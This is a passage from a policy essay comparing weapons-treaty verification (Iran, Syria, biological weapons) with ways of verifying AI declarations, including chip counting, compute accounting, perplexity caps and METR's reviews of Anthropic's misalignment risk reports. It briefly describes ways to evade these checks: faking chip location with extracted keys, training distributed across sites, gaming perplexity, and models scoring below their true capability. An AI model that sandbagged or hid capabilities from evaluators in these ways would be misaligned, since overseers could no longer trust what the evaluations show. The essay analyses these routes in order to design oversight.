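Even with the protocol, inspectors need some reason to look in a particular place. Satellite images can show construction, and suppliers' records can show where equipment went. People who worked on a programme may know about activities that neither reveals. The United States recently offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

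Such sources can also be wrong, and the governments that supply them have their own interests. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American and British officials insisted that their intelligence showed active weapons programmes. Inspectors visited sites identified in the intelligence and found no such programmes, and the inspectors were right. Outside information is therefore most useful for deciding where to inspect, and inspectors still have to check it on site.

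### Chemical weapons and the inspection nobody requests

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons for every party. A new member has 30 days to declare any chemical weapons and the facilities that made them, and must then destroy both while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch. Parties also declare commercial plants that handle certain chemicals, and inspectors visit a selection of them each year. The United States destroyed the last of the world's declared stockpiles in July 2023.

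Destroying a declared stockpile does not rule out undeclared weapons. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in September 2017. Less than six months later, someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England with a nerve agent of the Novichok family. Britain held the Russian state responsible. Russia denies responsibility.

On paper, the convention deals with undeclared sites better than the nuclear treaties do. Any party may demand a challenge inspection of any place in another party's territory, and the other party may not refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The inspected state may conceal unrelated secrets and negotiate how far inspectors can go inside, but it must make every reasonable effort to address the suspicion by other means.

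No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A request is a public accusation, and the accuser may have to reveal how it learned of the site. If the accused state moves the evidence in time, inspectors will find nothing and a guilty state will look innocent. The accused may also demand an inspection in return. After the Skripal poisoning, Britain asked the OPCW to identify the poison but did not request a challenge inspection in Russia. The possibility of a challenge may deter some cheating, but this becomes harder to believe each time a state suspects a violation and no one requests an inspection.

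### Syria's missing weapons

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 after a nerve-gas attack on Ghouta, near Damascus. It did so under American and Russian pressure and the threat of airstrikes. It declared a stockpile and 27 production facilities. OPCW (2026) reported in May that it had verified the destruction of all 27 facilities.

The declaration was nevertheless incomplete. The OPCW had been unable to confirm it since 2014, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). The organisation later gave Syria 90 days to disclose its remaining weapons, declare those connected with attacks on the town of Al-Lataminah and correct its original declaration. The Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR) says the government did none of this. In April 2021 the parties suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office in the organisation (OPCW, 2025), but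 Syria still did not disclose the weapons.

After President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, Syria's new government invited inspectors to search for undeclared chemical weapons. In May 2026 a team visited "high-priority undeclared locations" and found dozens of them, along with extensive documents, according to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

Reuters' *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026) reports that by September Syria had found another production facility and a previously unknown ingredient for nerve agents, and had declared two storage sites. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions destroyed there since 2014. Syria's UN ambassador complained that Israeli attacks had interrupted some of the work.

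Under the 2021 decision, Syria would regain its rights only after a report that it had completed all the required measures. The Executive Council restored them by consensus on 9 July 2026, according to *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support* (Eyon, 2026). The Council cited a "significant change in circumstances", according to *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (Euronews, 2026). Syrian state media reported in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026) that the OPCW's head again praised Syria's cooperation in late November.

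For more than a decade, inspectors could tell that Syria's declaration was inconsistent, but they could not find what was missing. Their doubts did at least prevent Syria from being confirmed as compliant.

### Biological weapons: forms without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons but has no inspectors of its own. A party that suspects another can call for formal consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, and Russia did both in 2022. Since the late 1980s, parties have exchanged yearly forms, called confidence-building measures, about subjects such as high-security laboratories, vaccine factories, unusual outbreaks of disease and past weapons programmes. Parties made a political commitment to send these forms, but the convention's text does not require them to. Even in recent years, when participation has been among the highest,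 only a little over half of the roughly 190 parties have sent them, and no one systematically checks what they write.

The Soviet Union took part in the exchange while running the largest biological weapons programme in history. Anthrax had leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 60 people, and the government had blamed contaminated meat. Foreign governments learned the scale of the programme largely from a scientist who defected in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

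Governments spent years negotiating a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that would have added declarations and visits. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets. The first objection has some basis. A biological weapons maker can use the same equipment as a vaccine factory, grow a dangerous stock from a tiny sample and clean up quickly, so inspectors can't rely on measuring quantities of material as the nuclear agency does. But even imperfect visits would let outsiders ask questions and learn something from a refusal to answer.

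In December 2022 the parties set up a working group to re-examine compliance and verification and asked it to finish by the end of 2025. That deadline has passed, and the convention still has no inspectors.

### When inspectors cannot get in

The IAEA has a legal right to inspect Iran's declared sites, but cannot do so without Iran's cooperation. In June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, after a long investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States later joined. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran suspended cooperation late that month under a law its parliament had passed. By November 2025 inspectors had returned to many facilities the attacks had not affected, according to IAEA (2025), but a second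 war began in February 2026. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that inspectors have not entered the bombed sites since the 2025 attacks, and that in the latest quarter they visited only the Bushehr power station.

The most serious gap concerns 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. Inspectors should normally verify such material every month, but they have not seen it since June 2025. The IAEA's director general has said it could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran chose to build them. Iran also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan just before the first attacks, and inspectors had planned to visit on the day the bombing started. The Associated Press reports that the agency still "does not know" exactly where the plant is.

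In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Iran's ambassador, Najafi (2026), defended his country by arguing that the attacks had made safe access "materially impossible". He relied on Articles 61 and 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which can allow a state to suspend a treaty when performance becomes impossible or circumstances change fundamentally. Yet he also said that Iran had not suspended its obligations but was unable to perform them. He pointed out that the agency had itself withdrawn its inspectors for safety reasons.

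The United States, which had bombed the sites, joined France, Germany and the United Kingdom in replying in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026) that no circumstances permit a state to suspend safeguards. The four states said that the agency saw no technical or safety reason to stay away and was ready to return at short notice.

Iran's argument has some force for a damaged plant that might be attacked again, but much less for the missing paperwork. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) notes that Iran has also withheld updated reports on its nuclear material, which it could send without letting inspectors in. The article also quotes President Pezeshkian as willing to accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. This condition suggests that Iran is also using access to bargain.

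### What happens after a finding

The IAEA's rules require its board to report non-compliance to the UN Security Council, but the board waited more than a year to report Iran. On 9 September 2026 it voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to make the referral, the first in 20 years, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). The earlier referral, in 2006, led to several rounds of sanctions. This time Russia and China voted against it, and either can veto action by the Council. The Arms Control Association considers action unlikely.

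Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that the agency's director general has since asked at a Council meeting for immediate access. When the IAEA's board met again on 19 November, the four Western governments were still asking Iran to let inspectors back in.

North Korea went further than Iran has, building a nuclear weapon even though inspectors had caught its false declaration within months. After the IAEA reported it to the Security Council in 1993, North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the NPT and negotiated, but it left for good in 2003 and tested a weapon three years later.

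Hidden programmes that were fully exposed usually came to light after a military defeat or political change, not through inspections alone. Iraq had lost a war, Syria's government had fallen, and South Africa had decided to disarm. In North Korea and Iran, inspectors established that the government had not accounted for its nuclear material. Other governments then had to decide how to respond, and they disagreed.

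## How declarations about AI could be verified

An inspector can check a declaration only if it makes a claim that could be false. Ukraine's promise of "other appropriate measures" under the AI convention makes no such claim. But if a government declares that a company keeps 20,000 advanced chips at a certain address, an inspector can go there and count them.

### What a state could declare

The table lists five things a government might declare about AI, starting with the easiest to check.

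| Declaration | How an outsider could check it | What makes this hard |
|---|---|---|
| How many advanced AI chips it has, and where | Count them and compare the total with sales records | Smuggled chips appear on neither list |
| Its large data centres | Visit them, and look for others in satellite images | Several small sites can do the work of a large one |
| That nobody carried out a training run above an agreed size | Account for what the chips were doing | The tools are immature and the data are secret |
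| That a company gave a model certain safety tests | Watch the tests or repeat them | The company might present a different model, and the tests may miss the danger |
| That its AI regulator is adequate | Examine its powers, budget, staff and past cases | Governments disagree about what is enough |

The declarations in the last two rows are hard to verify for different reasons. Anyone can find out whether a regulator has three employees or 300, but deciding whether 300 is enough takes judgment. Evaluating safety tests also takes judgment, but an outsider first has to establish which model the company tested.

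### Counting chips

Because few companies make advanced chips, inspectors could check a state's declaration against those companies' sales records. If manufacturers shipped 100,000 chips to a country whose government declares 92,000, the government would have to explain the other 8,000. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider tracking chips along the supply chain more reliable than searching for secret data centres.

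Inspectors could start simply, by visiting declared data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable today, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

Chips could also prove their location remotely. A chip would answer signals from servers around the world, and its response times would show the farthest it could be from each server. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds is at most 300 kilometres away. This reveals only a rough location and requires no visits. However, the chip identifies itself with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. Scher and Thiergart think chips probably need better security before governments can rely on this method.

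### Accounting for what the chips did

Suppose an agreement bans any training run that needs 5 million chip-hours or more, where one chip-hour is one chip working for one hour. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 21.6 million chip-hours available in 90 days. Its operator declares what the chips did, and inspectors confirm 95 percent of it. The other 5 percent is about 1.1 million chip-hours, too few for a banned run.

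But five such data centres would have 5.4 million unexplained chip-hours between them, which is enough. Developers are getting better at distributed training, which spreads a single run over several sites. Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

Confirming the 95 percent is the hard part. Inspectors could repeat a sample of the declared work and check whether the results match. They would need computers that both sides trust not to leak the company's secrets, and Scher and Thiergart expect such computers to be difficult to set up.

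Another approach is to limit what the chips can do. A group of 128 chips, for instance, could have fast connections to one another but only a slow connection to everything else. It could still send text to users, but it could not efficiently exchange the much larger amounts of data that distributed training requires. Inspectors would need physical access but would not have to see any code.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the connection between a data centre and the outside world. An inspector's device would record hashes of all the traffic, along with the times. A hash is a short code computed from data. It changes if the data change, but it does not reveal them. If inspectors later had doubts, the operator would have to show that its declared work matched the recorded hashes. This would make it hard to invent a false history,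 though inspectors would still need other methods to decide whether the declared work was allowed.

### Six kinds of evidence

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks, much as nuclear inspectors separate correctness from completeness. For AI, inspectors have to establish that declared work was what the operator claimed and followed the rules. They also have to rule out undeclared work in known or hidden data centres. Baker and colleagues draw on existing research and 18 expert interviews to identify six "layers" of evidence.

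| Layer | What it would observe | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Each chip's record of its own activity | Inspectors have to trust the supplier, and may have to replace insecure chips |
| Devices on the connections between chips | The data that chips exchange | The best versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors such as power meters | Whether the declared work accounts for all the computing done | Some technical problems are unsolved |
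| Whistleblowers | What employees have seen | Those involved may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between employees' accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Whatever spies and intercepted messages reveal | Other governments cannot easily check it |

The first three layers would rely on confidential analysis to protect secrets. Ideally, a sealed system that both sides had examined would compare the evidence with the declaration and report only whether they matched. Many of these technologies do not exist yet or have not faced serious attempts to defeat them. The layers that depend on people could provide some assurance with little preparation.

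Baker and colleagues argue that the layers are largely independent, so one can reveal what another misses. If three layers each have a 40 percent chance of revealing a violation, and their failures are unrelated, the chance that at least one reveals it is 78 percent. But a government that frightens its engineers makes both whistleblowing and interviews less likely to succeed, so the real chance could be much lower. Combining employees' evidence with hardware is safer, because threatening employees does not change a power meter's readings.

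*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compared eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements and found that many policies recur. There seems to be broad agreement on which tools to develop, although some proposals may have borrowed from others.

### Perplexity as a declared limit

Even complete records of computing would not show how capable the resulting model was. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI, proposed limiting "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people" in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

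Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity as the measure, following an earlier essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower scores are better. If a model consistently gives the correct next word fragment a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2, as though it were choosing between two equally likely options. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives the logarithm of perplexity for OpenAI's models, which fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 when the company's models began to solve open mathematical problems. That is a fall in perplexity from about 2.7 to 2.1.

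Developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same amount of computing. Perplexity reflects many of those improvements, which a count of chip-hours would miss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who prefers perplexity to computing power for this reason.

Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's scores and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that basing a limit on perplexity has serious drawbacks. Perplexity measures a model before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward good answers. A perplexity limit would therefore miss much of what makes models capable, and would push companies to do more reinforcement learning. Kaplan also considers perplexity easy to game.

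OpenAI's own scores support the first of these points. Mowshowitz observes that they barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, because nearly all the progress in that period came from later stages of training. A limit based on perplexity would hardly have detected that progress.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated the size of this gap from 19 models that anyone can download. Models with the same perplexity gained 6.9 points a year on a capability index, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. If the result also holds for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity would slow progress by about half at most, though even that might be worthwhile.

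Gaming is a harder problem because companies under a cap would want bad test scores instead of the good ones they usually want. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite on any text containing a Z, because it gives that text zero probability, yet it could be extremely capable. Inspectors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones.

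Each company also measures itself on its own private code, according to The Rupture Brief, so outsiders cannot repeat the test or compare companies. An independent body could solve this by testing every company's models on the same secret collection of recent texts. It would still need other tests to find models that scored below their true capability.

Constantin points out that OpenAI's proposal does not specify what the first limit would be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that exceeded it. Without these details, nobody could break such a commitment yet. Perplexity would work better as a figure that companies have to report than as a limit by itself. A sufficiently low score would then trigger a wider review.

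### What METR found at Anthropic

A wider review would have to assess an argument as well as a number. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes such an argument about misalignment, the danger that models pursue aims their developers did not intend. The argument rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. A reviewer can accept some claims and reject others.

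In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe in July. But they thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

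If reviewers could only agree or disagree with a company's conclusion, METR would have had to record agreement without noting the weakness in the method. That weakness matters more as models become more capable. A review body therefore needs a third possible finding, that the company has not shown its conclusion to be true. Chemical weapons inspectors in Syria spent years in a similar position.

METR (2026) had found the same pattern in March, when it reviewed an earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible" but considered several of the supporting claims weak. METR was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. A regulator deciding whether to allow a release would not have that reassurance.

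The terms of access affect how much a review can establish. Jurkovic and colleagues described their October review as "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers came to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested because they saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of the report.

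METR had much more non-public data for its next review, which concerned AI systems that automate AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again accepted that catastrophic risk was low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR's related study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to the study, METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. That concern is fair, but the redactions mean that readers have to trust METR.

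Such trust depends on the reviewer's independence. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and said that evaluators should not own shares in a company they assess or depend on it financially. But Anthropic still chose its evaluators and kept the right to redact. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports wider questions about evaluators' independence and the state of the science. An international body could at least appoint the reviewers itself and pay them from a common fund.

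There are signs that competitors would accept the same reviewer. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a pilot assessment of misalignment risks from the AI agents they use internally, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

A more basic difficulty is that reviewers may have too little to verify. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. Anthropic's eight claims partly meet this objection, but several are hard to prove wrong because they use terms such as "somewhat likely".

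### From "other appropriate measures" to a checkable promise

Suppose State M joins the AI convention and declares only that it will take "other appropriate measures". M has 60 lenders that use AI to decide on loans, and one company that trains large models. The eight steps below would turn M's declaration into something others could check.

| Step | What it would mean for M | Who could adopt it |
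|---|---|---|
| Common template | M states whom each measure covers, who enforces it and what would count as failure | Conference of the Parties |
| Named measures with dates | By 1 July 2029, all lenders must let refused applicants ask for a human review, and no company may release a large model until outsiders have tested it | M alone |
| Baseline | 15 lenders offer a review now, and 25 would by July 2029 without the measure | M alone |
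| Register | M lists every lender that uses AI and every data centre above an agreed size | M alone, or a willing group with a common threshold |
| Outside testing | Companies neither choose nor pay the testers | A willing group |
| Review body | Independent experts find the measures adequate, inadequate or not shown to be adequate | Conference, if the findings are advisory |
| Rule against weakening | M may replace a measure only with one that protects people at least as well, after six months' notice | Treaty amendment, or a willing group under a new protocol |
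| Consequence | If M does not correct a failure within a year, it must apply the convention's principles and obligations to companies | Treaty amendment, or a willing group under a new protocol |

The baseline shows how much M has promised. The measure will require another 45 lenders to offer a review, but 10 of them would have done so anyway, so its depth is 35 lenders.

Suppose M then reports full success. Testers send invented loan applications to 12 lenders and ask for a human review after each refusal. Two lenders do not reply, so M's report is incorrect. The reviewers also compare the register with M's list of licensed lenders, question the lenders missing from the register and find that four of them use AI too, so the register is incomplete. These checks require no new technology, though checking the company that trains large models would require some of the hardware described above.

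M could take several of these steps immediately by passing domestic rules and rewriting its declaration. The Conference could adopt the template and ask experts for advisory findings, although its consensus rule would let one government block a strict version.

A rule against weakening is harder to secure. If M wrote one into its own declaration, it could later remove the rule by amending the declaration. Amending the convention would solve this, but under Article 28 an amendment enters into force only after every party has accepted it. A protocol, an additional treaty for states that want to go further, would be more realistic, but like the nuclear inspectors' Additional Protocol, it would probably fail to attract the governments most likely to evade it.

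In the final step, the convention penalizes a state that fails to make its chosen measures work by taking away its freedom to choose them. Other parties might accept this more readily than trade sanctions, since M would have to do only what states on the first route have already promised.

The convention excludes defence and national security, so some of the most sensitive data centres would not appear on M's register. Governments that wanted to limit dangerous training runs would need a separate treaty, but could follow the same steps.

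### Spies, costs and better algorithms

Governments may fear that inspectors will steal the models they come to check. To reduce this risk, Baker and colleagues would limit verification to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and would have all sides vet the monitoring devices. Some devices could enforce rules as well as check compliance, which would give whoever controlled them considerable power, so several parties should have to approve any enforcement. These precautions help in principle, but neither the United States nor China is likely to let the other's devices near its best models until both have tried hard to break the devices.

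Cost is a weaker objection to inspection visits than to verification hardware. If four inspectors spent five days at each of 50 data centres four times a year, they would need 4,000 working days, or about 20 full-time staff. Governments that wanted the agreement to work could afford several times that number. Designing secure chips, replacing old ones and building trusted computing centres could cost far more. But governments can still fail to pay for a review system they created, as they have with the UN human-rights committees.

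Better algorithms weaken any limit based on computing. If the computing needed for a given capability halves every year, then after three years a company that stays under a fixed limit can build a model that would have needed eight times as much computing at the start. In the chip-hour example, if the banned run came to need 2.5 million chip-hours, the unexplained time at three data centres would be enough. Governments could lower the limit each year, but inspectors would then have to watch more and smaller sites.

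Governments could also restrict research on better algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how they might verify such restrictions. It notes that researchers need computing power to test their ideas and that few people can currently advance the field. Both facts would help inspectors. But a research ban would involve monitoring people and ideas as well as machines, and officials could abuse that power. The paper leaves open which research an agreement should prohibit.

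No device can make a government admit inspectors. As Baker and colleagues suggest, an agreement could at least make refusal itself a breach and let other parties presume that the state is hiding something. Iran's case shows that this may achieve little if the major powers disagree about how to respond.

Trade could give some governments a reason to accept inspectors. Baker and colleagues argue that the United States might be able to replace some of its broad restrictions on chip exports if it could verify how buyers used the chips. A country that depended on foreign chips might then let inspectors in to get more of them, though one that could make enough of its own would have much less to gain.
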